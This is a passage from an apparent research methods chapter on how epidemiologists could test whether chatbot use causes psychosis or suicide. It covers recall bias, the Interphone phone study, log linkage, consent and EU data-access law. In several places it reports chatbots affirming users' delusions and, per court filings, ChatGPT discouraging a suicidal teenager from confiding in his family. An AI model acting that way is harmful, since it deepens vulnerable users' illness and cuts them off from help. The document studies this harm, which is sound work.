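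Even a low rate of false alarms can distort a comparison when people have very different amounts of text. Suppose a coder wrongly flags one reply in 1,000 as affirming a delusion. Someone with 50 replies would have a 5% chance of at least one wrongly flagged reply, and someone with 1,000 replies would have a 63% chance. The measure "the chatbot ever affirmed a delusion" would then mostly reflect how much a person used the chatbot. Clinicians can prevent this by checking every flagged reply, if flags are rare enough.

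Coders should also not know which logs belong to cases, because someone who knows that a user later became psychotic may read an ambiguous reply as encouragement. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) partly blinded its human coder, who rated 111 replies to suicidal users without seeing the automated codes or which chatbot had written each reply. The study then dropped codes with poor agreement. One of these, with a kappa of only 0.28, marked replies that went along with users who wanted to talk to nobody else.

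In a case-control study, researchers could mix the conversations of cases and controls in random order and remove names, diagnoses and everything written after the index date. They should also withhold case status from the language model. Blinding will never be perfect, because some messages make it obvious that the user is unwell.

The coding system may also make different errors in cases and controls. The Stanford team developed and tested its codes on the logs of delusional users. Among controls, a novelist's dialogue or a fantasy game could trigger many more false positives, which would make harmful replies look common among healthy people and hide a real association. Researchers should therefore validate the coding separately in each group.

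Coding isolated messages can miss gradual change. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) recommends following whole conversations to see how certain the user becomes of a false belief and whether the chatbot continues to challenge it. The paper also warns that a transcript does not reliably reveal a person's mental state, so health outcomes have to come from clinical assessments or records.

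### When the conversation is a symptom

Someone in the early stages of psychosis may write delusional messages because they are ill. Counting those messages as exposure would treat a symptom as a predictor of the illness. Counting the chatbot's replies has the same problem, because a chatbot usually affirms a delusion only after the user has expressed one.

For illustration, suppose 100 of 500 cases wrote a delusional message to a chatbot in the month before they first saw a psychiatrist, as did 10 of 1,000 controls in the same month. The chatbot affirmed the belief for 30% of the people in each group, and this had no effect on anyone's health. The study would find 30 exposed cases and 3 exposed controls, so

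OR = (30 × 997) ÷ (3 × 470) = 21

The illness alone would have produced this very large association. Using a fixed exposure window that ends at the first symptoms, as described in the previous section, reduces the problem, but subtle changes may begin before anyone notices them.

Coding only the chatbot's behaviour also helps if researchers then compare people who wrote similar messages. In the example, the chatbot affirmed the beliefs of 30 of the 100 cases who expressed a delusion and 3 of the 10 controls who did, which gives an odds ratio of 1. However, this comparison depends on only ten controls, and it could hide real harm if earlier replies had led people to write delusional messages in the first place.

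*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found signs that users and chatbots influenced each other in logs from the Stanford project. Its statistical model used earlier delusional messages to predict later ones. The user's messages had a stronger immediate influence on the chatbot's than the reverse (5.68 compared with 1.25 on a log-odds scale), but the user's influence faded faster. The model fitted the logs better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could explain these patterns. All 19 users had delusions, so the analysis cannot show whether the chatbot's replies made anyone ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

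Researchers could score every model on the same test conversations, as in DelusionEval, and assign each user the score of the version they used, which would avoid relying on the user's own messages. Epidemiologists who study workplace hazards similarly estimate a worker's exposure to dust from their job title. A user's symptoms could not affect the score unless they influenced which version the user chose. But the score would be only a rough guide to the replies the user received. In the original DelusionEval conversations, most of which were with GPT-4o, 86% of replies showed delusion-related behaviour. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, 50% did. Moore and colleagues had expected a difference because they had chosen the original conversations for their harmful replies.

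## Recall bias and other errors in reported use

Few studies will have complete conversation logs for every case and control, so most will depend at least partly on what people say about their own chatbot use or a relative's. Some of these reports will be wrong. If cases and controls make the same errors, a real effect usually looks smaller than it is. If they make different errors, the study can make a harmless chatbot look dangerous or miss a real harm.

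### Why people misreport their use

The most ordinary reason for errors in reported use is forgetting. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that compared people's reports of their phone, social media and other digital use with automatic records. The correlation between reported and recorded use was 0.38, so the reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the records. The average report came within 5% of the average record in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers cannot correct reports by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Questionnaires about problematic use correlated even more weakly with recorded use, at 0.25.

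That review predates ChatGPT, but people do not seem to remember chatbot use any better. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* reports that 11.3% of online workers, when asked directly, said they had used AI to help complete a research study. Among 408 other workers who used ChatGPT every week and donated their histories, 68.4% had done so. The two samples differ, but about 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly. If those workers behaved like the donors, at least 43% of all surveyed workers should have said yes.

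Fear of admitting ChatGPT use does not seem to explain most of this gap. The researchers asked another group only how many statements on a list were true, which concealed each person's answer to the sensitive one. This group's estimate was higher, at 14.2%, but the difference could be due to chance. Many workers may have forgotten using ChatGPT, since the donors had used it in only 1% of the studies they completed.

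Embarrassment probably matters more when the conversations are personal. Cheng and colleagues found that people under-reported asking a chatbot to make judgments or decisions for them. When such a role was among a person's three most frequent in the logs, the person ranked it low or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for roles in which the chatbot helped people reach their own conclusions. People may also hide use that could get them into trouble. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it, although such signs are weaker evidence than a log.

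People who have had a psychotic episode or lost a child to suicide also want to know why it happened, so they have more reason than healthy controls to search their memories. News coverage and lawsuits suggest chatbots as a possible cause. A father who has read about "AI psychosis" may remember the nights his son spent typing, while the father of a healthy son may have forgotten similar nights. A family considering a lawsuit also has a financial interest in blaming the chatbot. Errors that differ between cases and controls in this way are called recall bias.

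Illness can also make people report too little. Someone who has lost insight may not describe their conversations as chatbot use, because they believe they were talking to a spirit or, like Ms. A, a dead brother. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites research that links larger errors in reported media use to depression and loneliness. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared reported and recorded use in 495 adolescents. Self-reported social media use over the past year correlated with symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, but use recorded by a tracking app did not. The correlation was very weak, and the self-reports and the app covered different periods. Still, a study that used only self-reports would have found an association that the recorded data did not support.

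Medical records add another source of error, because clinicians ask only some patients about chatbots. Suppose 20% of patients with psychosis and 20% of patients with depression used chatbots intensively, and clinicians asked 80% of those with psychosis but only 20% of those with depression. If researchers counted patients whose notes didn't mention chatbots as non-users, they would find intensive use in 16% of the patients with psychosis and 4% of those with depression. The odds ratio would be 4.6, even though the true value is 1. Researchers should instead treat chatbot use as missing data for patients who weren't asked.

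### How errors change the odds ratio

Two numbers describe how well a question identifies exposed people. Sensitivity is the proportion of exposed people whom the study records as exposed. Specificity is the proportion of unexposed people whom it records as unexposed. Together they determine how common the exposure appears:

observed exposure = sensitivity × true exposure + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true exposure)

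The first term counts exposed people whom the study identifies correctly, and the second counts unexposed people whom it mistakes for exposed. For illustration, suppose intensive chatbot use has no effect on psychosis, but cases remember it better than controls:

| | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| True exposure | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 70% |
| Specificity | 98% | 98% |
| Observed exposure | 20.6% | 15.6% |

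Among cases, observed exposure is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.206. The observed odds ratio is

OR = (0.206 ÷ 0.794) ÷ (0.156 ÷ 0.844) = 1.40

A true odds ratio of 1.0 has become 1.40 because controls forgot more of their chatbot use than cases did. A larger study would make this estimate look more convincing without reducing the bias. With 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.12 to 1.77. With 10,000 of each, it would run from 1.31 to 1.51.

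If shame or loss of insight meant that only 70% of the cases who had used a chatbot reported it, compared with 95% of the controls who had, a study would find an odds ratio of 0.71 for the same harmless chatbot, making it appear protective. For a chatbot that truly doubled the odds of psychosis, the study would find an odds ratio of only 1.26. Researchers therefore cannot assume that recall bias always exaggerates harm.

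Equal errors also distort the result. Suppose 20% of controls are exposed and the true odds ratio is 2.0, so that 33.3% of cases are exposed. If sensitivity is 70% and specificity 90% in both groups (again illustrative), the study would observe exposure in 30% of cases and 22% of controls:

OR = (0.30 ÷ 0.70) ÷ (0.22 ÷ 0.78) = 1.52

When exposure is rare, specificity matters more than sensitivity because false reports of exposure can outnumber true ones. If only 5% of controls were exposed, the same errors would reduce the odds ratio from 2.0 to 1.25. Perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 1.34, whereas improving specificity from 90% to 99% would raise it to 1.76. A study of intensive use should therefore ask questions that light users are unlikely to answer yes to by mistake, such as whether they often used a chatbot for more than three hours in a day.

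When exposure has more than two levels, equal errors can make an effect look larger as well as smaller. In the previous section's example of a health service, heavy use tripled the risk and light use had no effect. If half the heavy users who later became ill, and half of those who did not, described their use as light, light use would appear to raise the risk by 9%. If instead a tenth of the light users in each group described their use as heavy, the risk ratio for heavy use would fall from 3 to 1.95.

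### What relatives know

After a suicide, researchers have to ask other people about the person's chatbot use, and those people may know little about it. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, 63.3% had told no one, 28.0% had told a friend, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Researchers who study young people's deaths should therefore interview friends as well as parents, though most friends would not know either.

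These figures concern living people and only one purpose, but they suggest how much chatbot use a study could miss. Suppose 20% of controls used chatbots in this way, the true odds ratio was 2, and parents in both groups knew of 16.4% of the users and never reported use that had not happened. The observed odds ratio would fall only slightly, to 1.7. But the study would need about 1,400 cases to detect the effect, compared with about 170 if it identified every user, because it would record so few people as exposed.

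Sophie Rottenberg's family learned of her conversations with ChatGPT only after her death. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* reports that Rottenberg, who was 29, died by suicide in February 2025. She had been living with her parents, who knew she was depressed and had found her a therapist, but neither they, her best friend nor the therapist knew she was suicidal. Months later the friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had told to act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother had noticed her spending time on her phone in the mornings but had not realised she was talking to a chatbot for hours.

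Researchers who interviewed Rottenberg's parents before the friend's visit would probably have recorded no intensive use, but after the visit they would have had a detailed record. Her mother believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from confiding in other people and that she might otherwise be alive. The conversations show what Rottenberg told ChatGPT, but not whether she would have told anyone else without it.

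Searching devices is often the only way to find such use, but it creates a new bias if researchers or families search only the devices of people who died. Suppose 20% of both cases and controls sought mental health advice from chatbots, and doing so had no effect on suicide. If searches revealed 90% of the users who died (an illustrative figure), while the parents of living controls knew about 16.4% of the users in that group, the study would find use in 18% of cases and 3.3% of controls, an odds ratio of about 6.5. A study that asked living controls about their own use could err in the opposite direction, as an earlier section showed.

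The fairest solution is to search the devices of both groups in the same way, but living controls may refuse. If they do, researchers should first ask every relative what they knew before anyone looked at a device, and record the date of any later search. The main comparison could then use only what relatives in both groups knew without a search. Researchers could still use the recovered conversations to describe the deaths and to estimate how much relatives missed.

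### The Interphone study

Epidemiologists faced many of these problems when they investigated whether mobile phones cause brain tumours. As with chatbots, use was growing quickly and the press had publicised a possible danger. *Brain tumour risk in relation to mobile telephone use* (INTERPHONE Study Group, 2010) compared 2,708 people who had glioma, a type of brain tumour, with 2,972 matched controls in 13 countries. Interviewers asked participants about their past phone use, or interviewed a relative when the participant had died or was too ill.

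Regular users had an odds ratio of 0.81 for glioma compared with people who had never used a phone regularly. Taken literally, this would mean that phones protected people from brain tumours, which the researchers considered implausible. The odds ratio did not rise steadily with reported call time, but jumped from 0.71 in the second-heaviest tenth of users to 1.40 (1.03 to 1.89) in the heaviest tenth, who reported at least 1,640 hours in total.

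Some of the highest reports of phone use were hard to believe. Ten people with glioma, but no controls, reported more than 12 hours of calls a day. When the researchers excluded everyone who reported more than five hours a day (38 cases and 22 controls), the odds ratio fell from 1.40 to 1.27 and the confidence interval included 1. When they kept these people but counted their use as five hours a day, the odds ratio barely changed, to 1.38. Neither choice is clearly right, because people who exaggerate may still be heavy users.

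#### Checking reports against operators' records

*Recall bias in the assessment of exposure to mobile phones* (2008) compared Interphone participants' reported phone use with phone companies' records for 212 cases and 296 controls in three countries. The records covered two years on average. Participants reported 0.81 times as many calls as the companies had recorded, but 1.4 times as much call time. These averages were almost identical in cases and controls, suggesting no serious recall bias overall. But unlike controls, cases overestimated more the further back they had to remember. Few participants had records that went back far enough to measure this trend well.

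The average also did not show how widely individual errors varied. Suppose everyone in a study used a chatbot for two hours a day. Half the controls report one hour and half report four, while half the cases report half an hour and half report eight. People in each group are as likely to overstate their use by a given factor as to understate it by that factor, so the groups look equally accurate on average, but everyone who reports more than five hours a day is a case.

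Bouaoun, Byrnes and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Recall and Selection Biases on Modeling Cancer Risk*, tested whether errors of this kind could explain Interphone's result. They simulated 5,000 studies in which phones had no effect on glioma. In these simulations, cases overestimated their call time by an average factor of about 1.4, and their reports varied about 10% more than the controls'. The odds ratio for the heaviest tenth of users was 1.91, and lighter users appeared to have reduced risks, as in the real study.

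This simulation probably exaggerates the bias, because it assumed that only cases overestimated their use on average, whereas the operators' records had shown the same average overestimate in cases and controls. When Bouaoun and colleagues kept only the wider variation in cases' errors, 29% of the simulated studies produced a statistically significant result for the heaviest tenth of users, compared with 93% when they also included the overestimate. About 5% would do so if everyone reported their use perfectly. But the odds ratio in the real study was only 1.40, so a smaller bias than the one simulated could account for it.

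Another check supports the idea that patients were less accurate than controls. At the end of some interviews, researchers asked participants to hold a phone to their ear as if answering a call. Among controls, 95% used the side they had reported, compared with 72% of people with glioma. The discrepancies among patients went towards the side of the tumour about as often as away from it. This suggests poor memory more than blame, because patients who blamed their phones might be expected to over-report use on the tumour's side. Both brain tumours and psychosis can impair memory.

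#### How the errors affected the conclusions

The INTERPHONE Study Group concluded that bias and error prevented it from interpreting the higher risk among the heaviest phone users as causal. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the radio waves from phones as "possibly carcinogenic", partly because it could not rule out bias as an explanation for the positive findings.

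Swerdlow, Feychting and colleagues (2011), in *Mobile Phones, Brain Tumors, and the Interphone Study*, considered bias more plausible than causation. They noted that the heaviest users had no excess risk when the researchers counted calls, which people remember better than call time. Some of the highest odds ratios, including 4.80 for meningioma, were in people who had used phones heavily for only one to four years. Meningiomas usually develop slowly, so recent phone use is unlikely to cause them, and they suspected recall bias instead.

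Interphone cost €19 million and included more than 5,000 patients with brain tumours. Swerdlow and colleagues argued that further studies based on recall would add little, even if researchers conducted them carefully. A chatbot study that relied on recalled hours and found a higher risk only in the most extreme group would face the same dispute. Its researchers could better defend the finding if they had decided beforehand how to treat implausible answers and had compared reported hours with logs for both cases and controls.

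### Preventing and measuring errors

#### Checking logs in a subsample

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked users' answers on a short survey to automated labels of their conversations, so checking reports against logs is technically possible when a company cooperates. In a case-control study, researchers would need to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for cases and controls, and compare how widely the errors varied between the two groups.

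A small subsample can reveal a large difference in sensitivity. To distinguish a sensitivity of 95% from 70%, researchers would need about 32 exposed people in each group, or roughly 160 randomly chosen people per group if 20% were exposed. Distinguishing 85% from 80% would take about 900 exposed people in each group, but with a specificity of 98%, that difference would change a true odds ratio of 1 only to 1.07.

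But a log is not a perfect standard. In *AI-Assisted Submissions*, 76.5% of the people who donated ChatGPT histories also used another AI service more than once a month. If a person truthfully reported long conversations with a companion chatbot, a check against ChatGPT logs alone would count the report as false. People who agree to share logs may also remember their use better than those who refuse. Where the check is reliable, researchers can use it to estimate the error rates in reported use and correct the odds ratio, as a later section explains.

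#### Identical questions and uninformed interviewers

Cases and controls should get the same questions and the same help with remembering. Few participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues correctly named their most frequent use of chatbots, but when they were then shown an analysis of their own chatbot histories, 92% agreed that it was accurate. Letting people look through their conversations before they answer could help them remember. *The Controversy about a Possible Relationship between Mobile Phone Use and Cancer* makes a similar point about questionnaires that people complete at home, where they can consult their phone bills. An interviewer, however, can explain a confusing question.

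Interviewers may question cases more closely than controls if they expect chatbots to be harmful. To prevent this, researchers can withhold the hypothesis from interviewers and place the chatbot questions among others about sleep, drugs, work and social media. Hiding who is a case is harder, since an interviewer may notice that someone has recently been psychotic. Participants could instead answer the chatbot questions on a computer, which would present them the same way to everyone.

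Asking everyone identical questions does not change what they already believe, so someone who has spent weeks looking for an explanation for an illness can still make different errors from someone who has never thought about it. At the end of the interview, researchers could ask all participants what they had heard about chatbots and mental illness. If chatbot use were associated with illness only among people who had heard reports of a link, recall bias would be a likely explanation.

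#### Controls who are also ill

Controls who have recently become ill with something else have also had reason to think about what went wrong, so their memories may be more comparable with those of cases. But news coverage of chatbot harms is about psychosis and suicide, so someone with a broken wrist may go over the week before the accident without thinking about chatbots. Patients with severe depression are more likely to suspect a chatbot, but their illness may also lead them to use chatbots more. This is one reason to recruit them only alongside controls from the general population.

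#### Recording use before anyone becomes ill

The most effective remedy is to record chatbot use before the outcome occurs, when nobody yet has an illness to explain. Mobile phone researchers took this approach after Interphone. In *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk*, Feychting, Schüz and colleagues (2024) asked 264,574 people in five countries about their phone use and followed them through cancer registers for a median of seven years. For some participants, they also had three months of operators' records, which they used to replace each category of reported use with the average recorded use among people who gave that answer.

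People still misremembered their calls, but an undiagnosed tumour was much less likely to affect their answers. To reduce that possibility further, the researchers did not count tumours diagnosed in the first six months. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the risk of glioma was 1.07 times that of people with below-average use (0.62 to 1.86). This does not support Interphone's finding of a higher risk. However, only 149 participants developed glioma, so the interval is too wide to exclude a 40% increase.

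Psychosis is more common than glioma. At the illustrative incidence of 25 per 100,000 person-years, a cohort with the same 1.84 million person-years of follow-up would have about 460 first episodes. That would be enough to detect a doubling of risk if 5% of people used chatbots intensively and reported it accurately. But answers to a single questionnaire would soon be out of date, so researchers would have to repeat the questions every few months or obtain logs for the years in between.

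## Getting access to conversation logs and health outcomes

Chatbot companies record most conversations as they happen, so their logs do not depend on anyone's memory. But the companies seldom know which users later became ill. Hospital records and disease registries show who had a first episode of psychosis, and coroners' records show who died by suicide, but these sources contain little about chatbots. To use logs in a case-control study, researchers have to connect each person's chat logs to their health or death records, which epidemiologists call data linkage.

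Drug safety researchers can often avoid this step. The Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns for safer technology, suggests the US Sentinel System as one model for chatbot research. In Sentinel, health data stay with the hospitals and insurers that hold them, and researchers send in queries and receive only the results. This works for medicines because an insurer usually pays for both the prescription and the hospital stay, so it has records of both. With chatbots, the company holds the usage records and hospitals hold the diagnoses, so neither can tell on its own how many heavy users are also patients with psychosis.

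### What linkage requires

Researchers first need an identifier that appears in both the chatbot company's records and the health records. A chatbot account may contain little more than an email address or phone number, whereas a hospital has a name, a date of birth and a patient number. Date of birth and sex would not be enough even if the company had them. In a city of a million people with ages spread evenly from 0 to 80, about 17 people would share each combination (1,000,000 ÷ (365 × 80 × 2)).

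An email address is more distinctive. The company and the hospital could each use the same secret key to turn addresses into codes. An independent organisation that doesn't have the key could then match the codes without seeing the addresses, diagnoses or conversations. The method would miss people who gave the hospital and the company different addresses, so researchers should treat chatbot use as unknown for unmatched people.

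The logs must also go back far enough. If a patient's symptoms began on 1 March 2026 and researchers requested the log on 1 September, they would need 18 months of conversations to cover the year before the symptoms. A log that went back only one year would cover half of that year. A company may also sell its logs. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a blog post by the commentator Brinsa, reports that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories, and does not plan to ask the users for permission again. After such a sale, people might refuse to let the new owner share conversations they had entrusted to the old one.

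A log is much less useful without a record of which version of the chatbot wrote the replies. *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to test health chatbots with simulated users. The models changed without version identifiers that the team could trace, and the team could not find out whether location, earlier conversations or other account details affected the replies. An epidemiologist would therefore need the company's dated list of changes to the model, its hidden instructions and its safety filters.

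MedLog, a record format that hospitals have piloted, could serve as a starting point. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose it in *A global log for medical AI*. It creates a record each time a medical AI model is used, with nine fields that include the model version, the user, the input, the output and, where available, what happened to the patient. A hospital can add the outcome later under the same event number. The largest of four pilots covered 791,319 patients in New York.

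In another pilot, at an intensive care unit in Bern, staff had complained that an early-warning system sounded too many alarms just after patients arrived. The records showed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour. They also revealed a fault that staff could not see, in which the system's risk estimate fell as a patient's last laboratory test got older, even if the patient was about to deteriorate. Researchers found these patterns because model outputs and patient outcomes were in the same records. But MedLog identifies patients by their medical record number, which a consumer chatbot does not normally have.

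Finally, researchers need a secure environment where they can analyse the linked data but cannot copy the conversations out. Even with names removed, a conversation can identify the writer through details such as a brother's death or a dispute at work. To protect privacy further, the company could use software to code the messages within its own systems and release only summaries, such as hours of use per day. Outside researchers would then have to read at least a sample of the conversations to check the coding.

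### Missing conversations and shared accounts

Users can delete conversations before any researcher asks for them. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) says users can delete any conversation at any time, and describes a Temporary Chat setting for conversations that create no memories. Temporary chats may be missing from an exported history, and some people may use them for the topics that matter most to a study.

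Deleted logs bias a study when cases and controls delete them at different rates. Someone who has recovered from psychosis may delete conversations that are embarrassing or painful to reread. Suppose 20% of both cases and controls used a chatbot intensively, and it had no effect. Suppose also that 30% of the intensive users among the cases had deleted their logs, compared with 5% among the controls. If researchers took an empty history to mean no use, they would count 14% of cases and 19% of controls as intensive users. The odds ratio would be 0.69, and the chatbot would appear to prevent psychosis.

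Researchers can reduce this problem by asking everyone what they have deleted and when. A company might also have records of when an account was active after the text has been deleted. Those records could show that a person used the chatbot for four hours a night, but not what the chatbot wrote.

If a mother and her son share a chatbot account, each may seem to have written the other's messages. Researchers should ask who else used the account and, where possible, separate the messages by device or writing style before they know who is a case. They should also ask about every chatbot a person uses, because someone with a short ChatGPT log may use another chatbot heavily.

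### Consent when someone is psychotic or has died

A person in an acute psychotic episode may not understand what they are agreeing to. Researchers can wait to ask for consent until the person has recovered enough to decide, then confirm the decision at a later visit. In the meantime, they could ask only for permission to preserve a copy of the log without reading it. People who do not recover would still be left out, and they may be the ones most affected by intensive chatbot use.

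The content of a delusion may also affect consent. Ms. A, the patient described in an earlier section, believed that ChatGPT was testing her. Someone with that belief might refuse to share a log, or take the request as proof that the belief was true. If, for illustration, 40% of exposed cases and 60% of unexposed cases agreed to take part, and consent among controls did not depend on chatbot use, a true odds ratio of 2 would appear as 1.3.

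After a suicide, someone else has to decide whether researchers may read the person's chatbot conversations. The EU's data protection regulation covers only living people, although member states can make their own rules about the dead. A family may have the phone without its password, and the conversations may contain secrets about relatives or friends who are still alive. Controls have to decide for themselves whether to reveal conversations they may have shown no one. A cohort study can avoid much of this difference between cases and controls by asking healthy people at the start whether researchers may use their logs if they become ill or die.

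### Four ways to obtain the data

Researchers could ask users to donate their logs, link consenting participants' logs to their health records in a cohort or clinic, rely on a company to study its own users under outside audit, or obtain data that a regulator or court has forced a company to release. The table lists regulators and courts separately because they produce very different data.

| Route | Who is covered | Main selection problem | Privacy | Independence |
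|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated logs | People who still have their logs | Donors may differ from other users | Each person chooses what to share | High |
| Consented linkage | Users and non-users | Some people refuse or drop out | Researchers hold sensitive linked data | High if users supply the logs |
| Company study | All users of one company's products | No non-users, and some accounts have closed | Conversations can stay with the company | Low without a strong audit |
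| Regulators | Users of services the law covers | Smaller chatbots are left out | The regulator sets the conditions | High, though the company extracts the data |
| Courts | People involved in lawsuits | Severe cases and no controls | Private messages may become public | Each side selects its evidence |

#### Donated logs

If a chatbot has an export function, users can donate their logs without further permission from the company, but a study can lose most of its participants before it obtains usable logs. The earlier worked example had 500 cases and 1,000 controls, with an odds ratio of 2.0 and a confidence interval from 1.3 to 3.0. Suppose 70% of the cases recover enough to give consent, 60% of those agree, and 70% of those who agree still have usable logs. That leaves 147 cases. If 40% of the controls agree and 80% of those have usable logs, 320 controls remain.

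If none of this depended on chatbot use, the study might have 14 exposed cases and 16 exposed controls. The odds ratio would still be 2.0, but the interval would run from 0.95 to 4.2, so the result could be due to chance. If donation did depend on chatbot use, the odds ratio would be biased as well as imprecise.

Public collections of conversations cannot replace logs donated by a defined group of patients and controls. The Center for Humane Technology points out that WildChat, a large public collection, contains many conversations with obsolete models, and that people who want to share their transcripts may not be typical users. WildChat is also not linked to users' diagnoses.

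Collections of personal accounts have a similar limitation. The AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition invites adults who have noticed significant changes in themselves or someone else after prolonged AI use to submit their stories anonymously (Fairplay, 2026). Anonymity may encourage people to be frank, but researchers cannot link an anonymous story to a medical record.

#### Linkage in a cohort or clinic

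A cohort that asks for consent before anyone becomes ill can include people who have never used a chatbot. The Center for Humane Technology cites UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers study their data. At the illustrative incidence of 25 per 100,000, a cohort of that size would have about 125 first episodes of psychosis a year. It would take three or four years to accumulate the 350 to 510 cases calculated earlier as necessary to detect a doubled risk from intensive use. The participants would need to be mostly young, because UK Biobank's recruits, aged 40 to 69, were past the usual age for a first episode.

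In a nested case-control study of half a million people, researchers would need to obtain logs only for those who became ill and a sample of those who were well at the time. With 350 cases and ten controls for each, that would be at most 3,850 people. But the other participants' logs would have to remain available in case they were needed, so either each participant would have to save copies regularly or the companies would have to agree not to delete the logs.

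A clinic could begin sooner by asking every new patient, whatever their diagnosis, for permission to link their chatbot logs to their medical records. It would find cases much faster than a cohort study would, but it would still have to recruit controls from the population it serves. The patients would also already be ill when asked, so the problems of consent and deletion would return.

#### Studies inside a company

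Companies have the most complete exposure data. But neither OpenAI's estimates of mental health emergencies nor the 2025 study that combined a user survey with ChatGPT logs connected chatbot use to diagnoses or deaths.

OpenAI has begun to collect some of the missing health data for another purpose. According to its Health Privacy Notice, updated on 19 November 2026, certain users can connect ChatGPT to medical providers, Apple Health and Android Health Connect. They can share medical records, test results and prescriptions, including mental health information. OpenAI may therefore hold both a person's conversations and their diagnosis.

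These users would be a poor study sample. People may connect their records because they are ill, and someone who becomes suspicious during a psychotic episode may disconnect them. The notice lists uses such as answering users' questions, preventing fraud and meeting legal obligations, but not independent epidemiological research, so a study would probably need new consent.

The companies have a serious privacy argument against sharing conversation logs. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and someone could lose a job or a marriage over a leak. Users who feared that researchers would read their conversations might also stop asking for help. OpenAI states in the notice that it does not sell users' personal data, train its foundation models on synced medical records or use those records to target advertising. But it may use conversations that refer to the records to improve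 its models, depending on the user's settings. The risk of exposure is a strong reason to withhold raw text, but a weaker reason to refuse an analysis that releases only totals from a secure environment.

Critics object that the companies have a conflict of interest. The Center for Humane Technology says that existing research partnerships with AI companies are one-off and time-limited, and that researchers need inside contacts even to ask for one. Researchers must then trust that the data are complete, and those who depend on the company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results. Gorijavolu and colleagues make a similar point about HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI designed and runs on its own models. The Center has its own interest, because it advised the legal team in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

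Missing data can bias a company's study even if nobody intends to hide anything. In an earlier example, 150 of 200,000 heavy users had a first episode within a year, three times the rate among other people. Suppose 60 of those 150 had closed their accounts or been banned, and the company studied only accounts that were still open. It would count 90 cases, and the risk ratio would fall from 3 to about 1.8.

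An outside audit could detect this if it started early enough. The company could finalize the list of accounts before anyone knew who had become ill, and give the auditors a digital fingerprint of it. If an account were later removed, the list would no longer match the fingerprint. The auditors could also draw a random sample of logs themselves and rerun the analysis, with a contractual right to publish the results.

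#### Lawsuits as a source of logs

Lawsuits have made public some conversations that researchers would otherwise never have seen. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in April 2025 after using ChatGPT for months, and his family sued OpenAI. According to the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, the court filings describe ChatGPT discouraging him from talking to his family and mentioning suicide six times as often as he did.

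Researchers can check the first allegation directly against the log, because it concerns what the chatbot wrote. The second is harder to interpret, because a chatbot that repeatedly urged a user to contact a suicide helpline would also mention suicide often. Researchers would need to read the messages in context and compare them with the conversations of suicidal users who survived.

More logs may emerge, since lawyers in the coordinated California proceeding have told the court they plan to file more cases. OpenAI says it seeks only information relevant to each case, and that private details need careful handling in a public court. Lawsuits can provide exact wording, model versions and internal company documents that no volunteer could donate. But families decide whether to sue, lawyers choose which cases to take, and both sides choose which passages to quote. Lawsuits also have no controls,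 so researchers could not calculate an odds ratio from the logs, though they could use them to decide what to look for in a larger study.

### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be classified this way, according to Hajdari's (2026) *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply and must assess risks that include harm to users' physical and mental well-being. A study of psychosis or suicide could therefore fit the law's purpose.

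Article 40 of the Act lets "vetted researchers" request data that a designated company holds. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator that handles requests about ChatGPT, lists the conditions in its guidance, *Article 40 DSA* (2025). Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. They must also show that they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

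The regulator has 80 working days to send the company a formal request or explain its refusal, though it can extend this deadline. A team that applied in the first week of January 2027 could wait until late April or longer. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. A company could say it does not have the data if a user's conversations no longer existed.

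Researchers can request a broad range of data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples including the content that individual users saw, how they engaged with it, and the results of tests in which a company gave different users different features. Companies must also supply documents such as changelogs, which could help researchers work out which version of a chatbot a person used.

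Researchers need a legal basis to process personal data. Under the regulation's introductory recitals, this can be consent or research in the public interest, with further conditions for sensitive data such as health information. The public-interest basis could allow a study to include people too ill to consent. The recitals anticipate that researchers will combine the data with other sources, but Article 40 gives them no right to hospital records. A team would have to persuade a health service to take part, and find an environment to which both the company and the hospital could send data.

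#### Does Article 40 cover ordinary chats?

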